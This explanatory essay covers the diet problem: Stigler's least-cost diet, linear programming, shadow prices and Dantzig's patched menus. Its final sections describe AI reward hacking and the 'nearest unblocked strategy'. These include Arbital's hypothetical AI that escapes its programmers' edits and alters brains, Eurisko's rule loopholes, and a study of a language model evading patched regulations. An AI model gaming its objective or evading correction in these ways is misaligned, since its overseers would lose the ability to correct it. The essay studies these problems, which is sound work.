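# Omitted preferences in optimized recommendations: lessons from the diet problem

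## The diet problem and Stigler's answer

The diet problem is to find the cheapest set of foods that meets a list of nutritional needs. The American economist George Stigler posed it in a 1945 paper, *The Cost of Subsistence*, and worked out an answer for a man weighing 154 pounds, using prices from August 1939. His food for a year would be 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 57 cans of evaporated milk and 23 pounds of spinach. It would cost $39.93, or just under 11 cents a day.

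Hardly anybody would eat this diet. Each day it consists of about a pound of flour, more than three-quarters of a pound of beans (weighed dry), some cabbage, an ounce of spinach and a little milk from a can that has to last most of a week. But it meets every requirement Stigler set, at very nearly the lowest possible cost. It is unappealing because he left out other requirements, such as taste, variety and custom.

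Diet researchers have spent eight decades trying to put those missing preferences back into the problem, which makes it an unusually well-documented example of a general difficulty. The economics blog Conversable Economist extends the point to artificial intelligence, noting that a computer solves the problem as stated and that people tend to leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

### The problem as a linear program

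Stigler combined the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' retail prices for 77 foods with the daily nutrient allowances that the National Research Council recommended in 1943. He used nine of these allowances, counting calories as one. *The Stigler diet* (Collins, 2012) lists 3,000 calories and 70 grams of protein a day for the man in Stigler's problem. The other seven allowances were for calcium, iron, vitamin A, vitamin C and three B vitamins.

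The *objective* of an optimization problem is the single quantity to minimize or maximize, here the year's food bill. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable answer must meet, such as providing at least 70 grams of protein a day. Stigler's problem is a *linear program* because its objective and constraints all use weighted sums of the food quantities he had to choose. The bill is the sum of each food's price times its amount, and the protein total is the sum of each food's protein content times its amount. The *optimum* is the plan that scores best on the objective among the plans that meet the constraints.

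In symbols:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_{i=1}^{77} c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{77} a_{ij}\, x_i \ge b_j \ \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,9, \qquad x_i \ge 0$$

Here *x* is the amount of a food bought in the year, *c* its price, *a* the quantity of a given nutrient in one unit of that food, and *b* the year's requirement for that nutrient. The problem is to choose amounts of the 77 foods that minimize the total bill while meeting all nine nutrient requirements, with no amount negative. Stigler's version set only minimum levels for nutrients. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, gives a more general version that also has a maximum for each nutrient and a minimum and maximum number of servings for each food.

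*Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (Wallingford and Masters, 2025) starts with a smaller case of two foods and two nutrients. A serving of black beans costs 36 cents and contains 2.71 milligrams of iron. A serving of butternut squash costs 51 cents and contains 0.98 milligrams of iron and 745 micrograms of vitamin A. A 30-year-old woman needs at least 18 milligrams of iron and 700 micrograms of vitamin A a day. Only the squash supplies much vitamin A, so she needs 0.94 servings of it. Beans are the cheaper source of iron, so 6.30 servings of beans supply the rest of what she needs, and the day's food costs $2.75.

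That is the exact optimum, but she would starve on it, because the two foods together supply about 880 calories and she needs 2,330. The problem had no energy constraint. Wallingford and Masters then add one, along with a third food, corn flour. The optimum becomes 4.82 servings of corn flour, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash, at $2.48.

The more demanding problem has the cheaper answer entirely because of the corn flour, which is a cheap source of both energy and iron. Adding a food to the list cannot raise the minimum cost, because every diet that was possible before is still possible. A constraint only rules diets out, so adding one cannot lower the minimum.

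### Searching by hand, then exactly

Stigler wrote that "there does not appear to be any direct method" for solving such a problem, and he worked by eliminating foods. If a dollar divided between two foods buys at least as much of every nutrient as a dollar spent on a third, the third can never make the diet cheaper, so Stigler could cross it off.

In *Stigler Diet*, a forum user named Blithe Morning copied the resulting lists from the paper. Stigler cut the 77 foods first to 15 and then to nine: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cheddar cheese, beef liver, cabbage, spinach, sweet potatoes, dried lima beans and dried navy beans. The second cut removed margarine, green beans, potatoes, onions, dried peaches and dried prunes. Neither cut considered taste. Onions were removed because other foods supplied their nutrients for less, even though onions make a pot of beans easier to eat. Stigler then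 experimented with combinations of the remaining foods until he reached the diet that cost $39.93.

Stigler repeated the exercise at August 1944 prices. The war had made evaporated milk and navy beans more expensive, and both dropped out of the diet. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) reproduces the two diets side by side.

| Food | 1939 amount | 1939 cost | 1944 amount | 1944 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
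| Wheat flour | 370 lb | $13.33 | 535 lb | $34.53 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | $3.84 | none | none |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | $4.11 | 107 lb | $5.23 |
| Spinach | 23 lb | $1.85 | 13 lb | $1.56 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | $16.80 | none | none |
| Pancake flour | none | none | 134 lb | $13.08 |
| Pork liver | none | none | 25 lb | $5.48 |
| Total | | $39.93 | | $59.88 |

A man who followed this advice exactly would have stopped eating beans and started eating pancakes and liver because some prices had changed. People do respond to prices, but they seldom change their diets so drastically.

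In 1947, two years after Stigler's paper, the mathematician George Dantzig developed the direct method that Stigler had lacked. His simplex method starts from a plan that meets the constraints, then swaps one item at a time for another, never raising the cost, until no swap can lower it. That fall, Jack Laderman of the Mathematical Tables Project at the US National Bureau of Standards tried the method on Stigler's data. It was the first large computation in the field, with nine equations in 77 unknowns. Laderman gave each of nine clerks eight or nine of the 77 columns, and they needed about 120 man-days with hand-operated desk calculators. Dantzig recalled in a 1990 essay, quoted by Conversable Economist, that Laderman afterwards joined the worksheets into one large sheet, which the group called the Table Cloth and which later disappeared.

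The exact optimum cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents (about 0.6 percent) less than Stigler's diet. It contained beef liver in place of his evaporated milk. All five of its foods were among the nine on his shortlist, so he had not eliminated any food the optimum needed. The calculation took 120 man-days but made little difference to anyone thinking of eating the diet, which was still mostly flour and beans. It corrected Stigler's error in solving the problem, but the trouble with the diet came from the problem he had set.

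### What the dietitians had put in

Stigler knew that professionals arrived at much higher figures. Huiberts (2026) reports in *Applications of Stigler's Diet Problem* that the US Bureau of Home Economics put a bare minimum diet at $78 to $104 a year for 1939. Locks compares Stigler's diet with Hazel Stiebeling's cheapest comparable plan, which cost roughly 18 to 23 cents a day at 1938 prices, about twice Stigler's 11 cents.

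Stigler's own explanation was that the dietitians had considered palatability (how pleasant the food is to eat), variety, the prestige of particular foods and other cultural aspects of eating. Their method supports this explanation. Locks describes the plans that Stiebeling and a colleague, Ward, drew up in 1933 for families at four income levels. They sorted foods into twelve groups, including milk, potatoes, leafy vegetables, citrus fruit and tomatoes, eggs, and lean meat, poultry and fish, and each plan took something from every group. This ensured that the plans would resemble ordinary meals, whatever the foods cost.

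It would be a mistake, all the same, to read the whole difference as the price of taste. Stigler said himself that the official allowances were tentative, and that the body needs about thirteen minerals and a number of vitamins, some of them perhaps still undiscovered. His program had constraints for only a few. A diet that takes something from each of twelve food groups will probably supply many nutrients that nobody has yet measured, whereas a diet of five foods may not. So some of the dietitians' extra cost may have bought nutritional safety, whatever their reasons for spending it. Stigler also observed that a little more money would buy a great deal more variety, which makes it doubtful that variety alone could double the bill. (Later researchers put a price on palatability directly, by adding it to the program.)

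Stigler also hinted at a less flattering motive. Huiberts quotes his remark that "tax-supported bureaucrats and professors may also have another reason" for some of their practices, and notes that he never said what it was.

About his own diets he was quite clear: "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

### A lower bound is not a recommendation

Stigler computed the diet, which nobody was meant to eat, because he thought an analyst learns more by separating the cost of meeting physical needs from the cost of meeting them in a palatable and customary way. A dietitian's budget of $90 combines the two, so a reader cannot tell how much of the money keeps a man alive and how much lets him eat as his neighbors do.

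Requiring a nutritionally adequate diet to be palatable, varied and culturally familiar as well only narrows the choice of diets, so it cannot lower the minimum cost. Meeting the nine nutritional requirements and satisfying a person's tastes must therefore cost at least $39.69, and the analyst can establish this without asking about tastes. This lower bound holds only for the data used. Stigler pointed out that the price list left out almost all fresh fruit, nuts and fresh fish and many cheap vegetables, so a fuller list would have lowered the figure, perhaps by a good deal. Requiring more nutrients would have raised it. Nutrient content also varies within a food; one variety of apple has four times the vitamin C of another.

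International agencies now use much the same reasoning. *Are healthy foods affordable?* (Masters, Wallingford and colleagues, 2025) defends least-cost diets as a way to find out why people eat badly. If the cheapest healthy diet in a region costs far more than it does elsewhere, the remedy lies in farming and food distribution. If the diet is about as cheap as it can be and people still cannot afford it, they need higher earnings or social assistance. If they can afford it but buy other foods, the cause must be something else, such as preferences, aspirations, or the time and fuel that cooking takes. An analyst who built local preferences into the benchmark would confuse the last case with the first two, because a population with expensive tastes would appear to face high prices or low incomes.

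The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations and the World Bank calculate such figures every year. Their benchmark uses the cheapest local items within each food group of a standard healthy diet, whereas Stigler used the cheapest source of each nutrient. Masters and colleagues also cite the definition of food security that governments adopted at the 1996 World Food Summit, which covers people's "dietary needs and food preferences". The cost figure measures only part of what this definition covers.

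An *omitted preference* is something the person cares about that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. Stigler's program has many, and none is a mistake when the question is how little money could keep a man nourished. They become mistakes when somebody treats the optimum as a recommendation of what the man should eat. Checking the arithmetic will not reveal how somebody is using the result, because the numbers can be the same in both cases.

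A budget can turn the minimum-cost diet into a recommendation without anyone noticing. Saul Gass, an operations researcher at the University of Maryland, described the diet as "a base line for government funding and school lunch planning" in INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000). That is reasonable for a baseline to build on. But if a government paid a man exactly $39.69 a year for food at 1939 prices, he could stay nourished only by eating the optimal diet, so the payment would amount to a recommendation of flour and beans even if no official mentioned them.

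Poverty lines raise the same issue on a larger scale. The first official US line, in the 1960s, grew out of Mollie Orshansky's work. She multiplied the cost of a low-cost adequate diet by three because families then spent about a third of their income on food. As an illustration, applying her rule to the 1939 figures would put a man's poverty line at about $120 a year with Stigler's diet and at $234 to $312 with the Bureau of Home Economics'.

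Huiberts doubts that the omission was as innocent as Stigler's disclaimer suggests. In 1946 Stigler published an argument against the minimum wage, in which he linked the case for abolishing poverty to undernourishment and held that income assistance should come either with dietary education or in kind, "expertly chosen". Huiberts concludes that Stigler introduced the diet problem to support his policy views. The evidence for this is circumstantial (a paper from the year after the diet problem and an aside about bureaucrats), and the lower bound would be just as valid if Huiberts were right. Still, his argument is a fair warning that a very low figure for subsistence is useful to people who want to spend little.

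Huiberts's later cases are more troubling because officials were planning food for people who could not buy something else. In 1971 Sitansu Mittra of Penn State University began applying the diet problem to meals in Pennsylvania's prisons, and in 1975 he described the project as "fully operational with high success". Huiberts also cites a 2020 report on American prison food, according to which quality declined seriously in the 1970s, partly because rigid central planning supplied the required nutrients and nothing more. Of the incarcerated people who answered the report's questionnaire, 94 percent said they could not eat enough to feel full. This does not show that linear programming caused the decline, but it does show that meals planned only to meet minimum requirements can leave people hungry.

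Huiberts's other case is the Gaza Strip, whose land and sea borders Israel closed in 2007. In its documents, Israel's defense ministry calculated a minimal basket that would prevent malnutrition, with intakes for each age group and sex to a hundredth of a gram, and concluded from it that 106 trucks of goods a day would be adequate. Huiberts thinks the officials may have used a variant of Stigler's program, but she infers this from features of the documents and cannot confirm it.

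She cites, against such uses, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which stated in 1999 that the right to adequate food does not reduce to "a minimum package of calories, proteins and other specific nutrients". Food must also be culturally acceptable, among other things. She thinks the diet problem's assumptions fundamentally conflict with that right. This seems correct when the diet is used as a ration, but too strong when its cost is used only as a measurement. A government that fully accepts the committee's reading can still use the minimum cost, since a person who cannot afford the package cannot afford an acceptable diet that contains it.

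## Why the cheapest plan is a few foods in large amounts

Stigler's diet and the exact optimum each contain five of the 77 foods he considered. The prices of 1939 determined which foods these were, but the cheapest diet would have contained only a few foods at any prices. A small invented example shows why.

Suppose a shop sells three foods. Per 100 grams, flour has 350 kilocalories and 10 grams of protein and costs $0.10. Beans have 340 kilocalories and 22 grams of protein and cost $0.20. Chicken has 200 kilocalories and 25 grams of protein and costs $0.80. A man needs 2,400 kilocalories and 90 grams of protein a day. Writing *f*, *b* and *c* for the amounts of flour, beans and chicken in units of 100 grams, the problem is:

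$$\text{minimize } 0.10f + 0.20b + 0.80c$$

$$\text{subject to } \quad 350f + 340b + 200c \ge 2400, \quad 10f + 22b + 25c \ge 90, \quad f, b, c \ge 0$$

### Why a corner is always cheapest

If we leave out chicken for now, each plan is a point on a graph, with flour on the horizontal axis and beans on the vertical axis. The plans that supply exactly 2,400 kilocalories form a straight line, and so do the plans that supply exactly 90 grams of protein. The acceptable plans lie on or beyond both lines and make up the *feasible region*, which has straight edges that meet at corners.

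Plans that cost the same also form a straight line. Sliding that line toward zero lowers the cost, and the last place it touches the feasible region is a corner. (If the line is parallel to an edge, it touches the whole edge, but the corners at the ends of that edge are just as cheap.) Van Roy and Mason, in their lecture notes *Linear Programs*, prove that this holds in any number of dimensions, and so for any number of foods.

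With chicken back in, the example has five corners:

| Foods in the plan | Flour | Beans | Chicken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour and beans | 516 g | 174 g | none | $0.865 |
| Flour | 900 g | none | none | $0.90 |
| Beans | none | 706 g | none | $1.41 |
| Flour and chicken | 622 g | none | 111 g | $1.51 |
| Chicken | none | none | 1,200 g | $9.60 |

Every other acceptable plan is a blend of these five, sometimes with extra food added. A blend's cost is an average of its parts' costs, so no blend can be cheaper than flour and beans, the cheapest of the five.

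A computer cannot list the corners like this for a problem of realistic size. Stigler's data give about 460 billion combinations of conditions to check, though most do not produce an acceptable diet. Each swap in the simplex method leads from one corner to another, so the method can skip most of the list. The solver in Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* reaches the optimum in 14 steps.

### Counting the foods

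No corner in the table uses all three foods. A constraint is *binding* when the plan meets it exactly. It takes three exact conditions to determine the amounts of three foods at a corner, each either a binding nutrient requirement or a food whose amount is zero. The example has only two nutrient requirements, so at least one food must be at zero.

The same counting argument works for any number of foods. If there are 77 foods and five nutrient requirements bind, at least 72 foods must have a quantity of zero, which leaves at most five in the diet. Van Roy and Mason apply the argument to factories. A firm can earn the highest profit while making no more kinds of product than it has scarce resources, however many kinds it could make.

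Stigler's problem fits this exactly. Google finds that the five-food optimum supplies precisely the required amounts of five nutrients: calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C. The other four are in surplus, with 147 grams of protein against a requirement of 70, and five times the required iron. (Google's total is $39.66, three cents below the figure from 1947.)

Bassi, in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, repeated the exercise with 117 foods at July 1975 prices and 16 nutrients. The cheapest diet had seven foods and met seven of the requirements with nothing to spare. When Bassi kept only Stigler's nine nutrients, at their 1975 levels, the diet had six foods. The seven additional requirements therefore added one food and $20.44 to the annual cost. Foytik (1974), in *The Economy Diet*, likewise found that a program with nine nutrient minimums and no other constraints produced a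 diet of only six or seven foods.

Newer versions of the diet problem produce slightly more varied diets. Wallingford and Masters use 22 nutrients, many of which have a maximum as well as a minimum, and their program picks 11 of 60 foods for a woman and eight for a man. In both cases, the number of foods equals the number of binding constraints. They credit the extra limits with making modern least-cost diets more varied and palatable than the early ones.

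Since so few foods have to supply everything, the amounts are large. At Stigler's prices, Google's solution comes to about 378 pounds of dried beans and 299 pounds of flour a year, which together account for 83 percent of the cost. Nothing in a linear program makes the second pound of beans less attractive than the first. If beans are the cheapest way to get the next gram of calcium, they stay the cheapest until another constraint takes effect.

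Because the cheapest plan is at a corner, it can also change abruptly when a price changes. When Wallingford and Masters doubled the price of fat-free milk, whole milk completely replaced it in the woman's diet, although the cost of the whole diet rose by just one cent a day.

### What each requirement costs

The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much the lowest possible cost rises when the constraint tightens by one unit. To get one more gram of protein from the same number of calories, the man in the example can eat 7.9 grams less flour and 8.1 grams more beans. He saves 0.79 cents on flour and spends 1.63 cents more on beans, so the shadow price of protein is about 0.84 cents a gram.

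Algebra gives both shadow prices at once. Let *u* be the price of a kilocalorie and *v* the price of a gram of protein. At the optimum, each food in the plan must cost exactly what its nutrients are worth:

$$350u + 10v = 0.10, \qquad 340u + 22v = 0.20$$

The solution is *u* = $0.0000465 and *v* = $0.00837. At these prices, 2,400 kilocalories are worth $0.112 and 90 grams of protein are worth $0.753, which add up to the $0.865 bill.

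The nutrients in 100 grams of chicken are worth 200*u* + 25*v*, or about $0.22, but the chicken costs $0.80. Forcing 100 grams of it into the plan should therefore add $0.58. Solving the problem again with that much chicken confirms this. The new plan has 612 grams of flour, 17 grams of beans and 100 grams of chicken, and costs $1.45.

A shadow price holds only for limited changes. Once the man eats 111 grams of chicken, there are no beans left to replace, and each further 100 grams adds $0.74 to the cost. Based on the shadow prices in a NEOS Guide example, allowing one more serving each of milk and bread should save about 19 cents, but the actual saving is 16 cents because the corn they replace also runs out.

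A requirement that the diet already exceeds has a shadow price of zero. Stigler could have doubled his protein requirement without raising the cost.

### What a liking for chicken is worth

The example omits how much the man enjoys chicken, which has the same effect as setting that value to zero. If the pleasure of eating 100 grams of chicken is worth 65 cents to him, an analyst who knew this could subtract 65 cents from the price of that amount in the objective. The optimum would then move to the corner with 622 grams of flour and 111 grams of chicken.

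This is an improvement, but the diet still has only two foods and no longer includes beans. The plan also changes abruptly with the value chosen. Below 58 cents it contains no chicken, between 58 and 74 cents it contains 111 grams, and between 74 and 80 cents the man eats 1,200 grams of chicken and nothing else. Above 80 cents there is no optimum, because each extra serving gives more pleasure than it costs. A real person would tire of chicken well before that, but a fixed value per gram doesn't account for this.

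### Four faults behind the same plan

A plan can leave out chicken for several reasons. In each row of this table, the program returns the original 516 grams of flour and 174 grams of beans, but the fix differs from row to row.

| Fault | What is true | What the program contains | Plan after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference missing from the objective | 100 g of chicken gives 65 cents' worth of pleasure | No value for pleasure | 622 g flour, 111 g chicken |
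| Missing constraint | The man insists on 100 g of chicken a day | No minimum for chicken | 612 g flour, 17 g beans, 100 g chicken |
| Wrong weight | The pleasure is worth 65 cents | A value of 30 cents | 622 g flour, 111 g chicken |
| Wrong data | Chicken costs 20 cents | A price of 80 cents | 622 g flour, 111 g chicken |

The analyst's choice of repair matters even when two repairs give similar plans today. If chicken went up to 90 cents, a man who merely enjoys it would be better off without it, but a man who insists on it would still want his 100 grams.

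Foytik ran into more than one of these faults. Foytik considered the prices the most suspect data in the study because they mixed official averages for 1972 with prices from local stores in 1973. Foytik also expected the program to choose flour, yeast and baking powder in proportions that no cook could use, because no constraint required the ingredients to combine into something edible. Foytik supplied that constraint by replacing the separate ingredients with fixed recipes for bread doughs and pasta casseroles.

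Researchers now find similar faults when language models turn a written problem into an optimization program. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) has separate categories for omitted objective terms, incorrect objective terms, omitted constraints and wrong parameter values. The most common error for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, was an incorrect objective term, at 12.8 percent. Omitted constraints came fifth, at 10.1 percent. *ORThought* (2025), which covers logistics problems, also found that models wrote elements incorrectly more often than they omitted them.

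Omission may be a larger problem than these tests show, because they can count only the requirements that a problem description states or implies, and the man's liking for chicken might not appear there at all. Even within the descriptions, the implied requirements are the hard ones to capture. *SemOPT* (2026) examined the 40 errors that remained after its own correction method and found that most arose in the mathematical model, where constraints were the largest source. It attributes this to the fact that constraints carry a problem's implicit requirements.

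### Is the optimizer to blame?

As with Stigler's diet, the fault in all four cases lies in how the problem was stated, not in how it was solved. Still, a comparison with random choice shows that optimization makes the result worse.

Another method that ignores taste is to pick at random, with equal probability, from all the mixtures of flour, beans and chicken that supply exactly 2,400 kilocalories and at least 90 grams of protein. Yet the average pick contains about 410 grams of chicken, and only about one in 80 contains less than 10 grams. The average pick also costs $3.97, more than four times as much as the cheapest plan, so nobody would recommend this method.

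Choosing at random gives the man too much chicken on some days and too little on others. Minimizing cost removes the chicken every time, because other foods supply the same nutrients for less money and the program assigns no value to taste. The same will happen to any omitted preference that costs money to satisfy. A man whose favorite food was beans would hardly notice the omission, because beans are cheap. The person who wrote the program is responsible for leaving taste out, but optimization turns that omission into a diet with no chicken.

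### Livestock feed

Farm animals do eat least-cost diets. IBM's *Linear Programming-Feed Manufacturing*, an early manual for feed companies, warned that firms without linear programming often could not compete on cost. Pesti, Choct and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching the principles of least-cost poultry feed formulation utilizing the Solver function*, report that least-cost feed formulation has changed little since the 1950s.

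The method suits livestock feed because the farmer, who buys the feed but doesn't eat it, wants cheap growth. An animal's tastes matter to the farmer mainly when they affect how much it eats. Because they do, feed makers need palatability limits too. Pfeiffer, in *A Computer Program for Least Cost Livestock Feed Formulation*, calls the cheapest blend desirable only if it meets standards for palatability as well as nutrition.

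In IBM's example, a feed for broiler chickens, nine of the 18 ingredients have a minimum or maximum; crab meal, for instance, can make up no more than 5 percent of the feed. According to IBM, feed makers limited ingredients because they had no precise measure of palatability, odor or texture. They sometimes required a minimum of fish meal, whey or alfalfa because these seemed to contain unidentified growth factors.

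Even the farmer's objective is only roughly right. Pesti and colleagues think the real problem with least-cost feed is that it treats the most profitable nutrient levels as known. These levels are seldom known, because they change with prices. The cost of meeting a fixed specification is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the feed maker optimizes in place of the profit the farmer wants.

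Foytik doubted that people were too different from livestock for linear programming to plan their meals, but planning for people took many more rules. To make the diets of two married couples acceptable, Foytik added 35 palatability requirements, such as at least eight pounds of meat a month and no more than 12 pounds of bananas. The retired couple's shopping list grew to more than 20 items, and their monthly bill rose from $15.20 to $28.60. Many of the amounts were exactly at a limit, including 12 pounds of bananas, five of onions and four of cabbage. The program added only as much variety as the rules required, and Foytik called the rules arbitrary.

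## Forbidding bad answers one at a time

When an optimizer returns a ridiculous diet, the natural response is to forbid whatever made it ridiculous and run the program again. A *patch* is a constraint added to forbid a bad answer after the optimizer has returned it. George Dantzig, who developed the simplex method, spent several days in the early 1950s adding patches to a program that planned his own meals.

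### Dantzig's diet

Dantzig had moved to California to work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his doctor had told him to lose weight, so he decided to let a linear program plan his meals. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy, because people in their field solved models to produce plans for others to follow. Conversable Economist quotes Dantzig's account at length.

Dantzig didn't want to save money, so he needed a new objective. He reasoned that people on a diet are always hungry, so the program should maximize the feeling of being full. He used the weight of each food minus its water as a proxy for fullness. He kept the diet under 1,500 kilocalories a day and fed punched cards with data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer. He told his wife, Anne, to cook whatever diet the program produced.

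Anne found the first menu "a bit weird but conceivable", until Dantzig added that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid and wrongly gave its water content as zero, so the program counted its whole weight as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

The next day's menu called for 200 bouillon cubes. This time the fault was a missing constraint, because the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. Dantzig stirred four cubes into a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why there was no limit, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt. The limit was an *unstated constraint*, one that a person would insist on but doesn't mention, often because it seems obvious.

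Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day. He remembered this as the origin of upper bounds in linear programming, which are limits on how much of one item the plan may contain. The cap didn't limit the total salt in the diet, so another salty food could have replaced the cubes.

The next menu included two pounds of bran a day, because the program also lacked a limit on how much bran a person can digest. Anne doubted that Dantzig would even make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered him a couple of cupfuls at most. He added an upper bound on bran, and the new menu was almost identical, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. He put this down to the two foods' similar nutritional contents. But the objective also scored molasses too highly, treating it as very filling because it contains little water, and a cap on bran could not correct that.

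At this point Anne took over. She had been studying the menus and found some good ideas in them, and she told her husband she would put him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds on it.

Dantzig published this anecdote in 1990, and other tellings give different amounts. The amounts can't all be right, since two pounds of molasses contain well over 1,500 kilocalories. The weight loss is also evidence of Anne's judgment more than the computer's. Still, the story describes a familiar difficulty. Anne could tell at once that a menu was absurd, but nobody had listed beforehand everything that would make it so.

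### Banning beans

The switch from bran to molasses is easy to reproduce in the invented shop that sells flour, beans and chicken. Its cheapest plan was 516 grams of flour and 174 grams of beans, for $0.865. Suppose the man complains about the beans and the analyst bans them. Meanwhile, the shop has started to sell lentils, which have 350 kilocalories and 24 grams of protein per 100 grams and cost $0.23. Writing *l* for the amount of lentils in units of 100 grams, the new plan must satisfy:

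$$350f + 350l = 2400, \qquad 10f + 24l = 90$$

The solution replaces one legume with another. It consists of about 533 grams of flour and 153 grams of lentils and costs $0.885.

Lentils would not have entered the plan while beans were allowed, because at the old shadow prices the nutrients in 100 grams of lentils were worth 21.7 cents, slightly less than the lentils cost. Once beans are forbidden, lentils are the closest substitute in everything the program measures.

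Whether the patch worked depends on why the man complained. If he dislikes the taste of beans in particular, he has paid two cents to get rid of them and should be satisfied. If all legumes upset his stomach, the patch has achieved nothing. The program contains the same constraint in both cases.

An analyst who suspects the second reason can ban all legumes. The cheapest plan is then only flour, 900 grams of it for $0.90. Capping flour at 500 grams adds 325 grams of chicken and raises the cost to $3.10. After three restrictions, the man has a dinner he might eat, mainly because the shop sells nothing else that the restrictions allow.

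Dominguez Velad's *Diet and Other Input Models* adapts a textbook example that ends in a similar way. Eight kinds of precooked dinner must supply a week's requirements of four vitamins. The cheapest answer is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, for $88.20. The revised problem limits all the dinners at once, to between two and ten packages of each, and adds limits on sodium and calories. No diet can meet all the requirements until the weekly sodium limit is raised from 40,000 to 50,000 milligrams. The answer then costs $117.90 and has ten packages each of ham, macaroni and meat loaf, about nine of spaghetti and five of beef, and two each of chicken, fish and turkey.

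Dominguez Velad calls this "at least a start toward a palatable diet", which is fair. Six of the eight amounts are exactly at a limit, the plan amounts to about seven dinners a day, and the new sodium limit is roughly three times the maximum in US dietary guidelines. But the macaroni problem cannot recur, because every food now has a cap and the program has no uncapped substitute to use.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

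People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, call what happened with the molasses "nearest unblocked strategy." The article of that name in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, argues that penalizing one bad behavior often leads an AI system to the most similar behavior that escapes the penalty.

Its example is an AI that maximizes human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine, and after they penalize every prohibited drug, it plans to invent a new one. After further patches, it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then advertising the drug. When the programmers penalize persuasion as well, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and seems to behave well. Eventually it becomes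 too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it discovers that it can alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

In symbols, let $U_i$ be the AI's objective in round *i* and $X_i$ the best plan it can find. The programmers dislike $X_i$ and add a penalty $P_i$ that is negative for plans of that kind:

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

The next plan may be acceptable. But when the AI's options expand, the new optimum $X_{i+1}$ is likely to be very similar to $X_i$, changed just enough to avoid the penalty. In the bean example, the options expand when lentils become available.

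According to Arbital, this problem is likely only under three conditions. First, the system searches for whatever scores well on some criterion, so a plan similar to a blocked one scores well for the same reasons. Second, the domain is too rich for people to list all the similar plans. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that someone who forbids the center square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Third, nobody has specified exactly what is valuable. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules define a win.

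Dantzig's diet meets only two of these conditions. His program searched by score, and nobody had specified what makes a diet good. Those two conditions were enough to produce the molasses, but the list of foods was finite, so he could have ended the patching by putting a cap on every food.

A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes how Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships could trade places with fresh ones. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design had a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

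More recently, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model to score well under simulated regulations and turned each loophole it found into a new written rule. They continued for 100 rounds in five of the simulations. The best scores generally came early, but the model kept finding loopholes to the end. Later attempts often scored poorly, used the same mechanism as before, and conformed more closely to the wording of the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches addressed the visible scoring but not the mechanism. They also acknowledge that their simulations simplify how real institutions close loopholes.

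### Strange extremes

Patching is harder when the next-best answer is also strange, and Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives a reason to expect that it often will be. It argues that for most objectives people might write down, the highest-scoring solution is an extreme one that they would find bizarre. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, proposed giving AI the goal of making people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because it could fit more of them in at that size. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

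Linear programs have their optima at corners, but a corner need not be bizarre (flour and beans is one), and with a nonlinear objective the best plan may lie well inside the limits. If the man enjoyed each extra serving of chicken less than the last, his best amount could be moderate. Extremes do harm when the objective omits something people care about. Arbital accepts this and grants that an agent whose objective covered everything people value would be safe from the problem, but doesn't expect such an objective to be easy to write.

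The article also considers agents that aim only for "good enough". Suppose an agent filling a cauldron scores 1 if the cauldron receives at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise. Extra water earns nothing, but the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building helpers that keep pouring. Forbidding the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material doesn't prevent a flood either, because it can build light machines that build others. These thought experiments concern agents far more capable than a diet program. They show that such patches can fail, but not how often they would.

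Arbital recommends replacing the list of forbidden behaviors with a conservative list of permitted ones. Foytik's fixed recipes did this for diets. The drawback is that the program can't discover a good dish that nobody has listed.

In the comments on the *Nearest unblocked strategy* article, a reader addressed as Paul raises a different objection. He agrees that maximizing a goal minus some ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so he expects sensible developers to build something else.

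### Learning the point of a patch

Armstrong's post imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and so on through the colors. Armstrong suggests that instead of needing a new rule each time, the robot should treat the existing rules as examples and look for what they have in common. It might then conclude that it shouldn't break vases at all. More ambitiously, he hopes that a system given rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people could learn that it shouldn't imprison small children.

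Dantzig's patches suggest why this is plausible. After the bouillon and the bran, almost anybody could have guessed that two pounds of molasses was also unacceptable, because a diet shouldn't contain far more of a food than people normally eat. A linear program can't infer this rule because it lacks information about what people normally eat, which a language model gets from training on a great deal of human writing.

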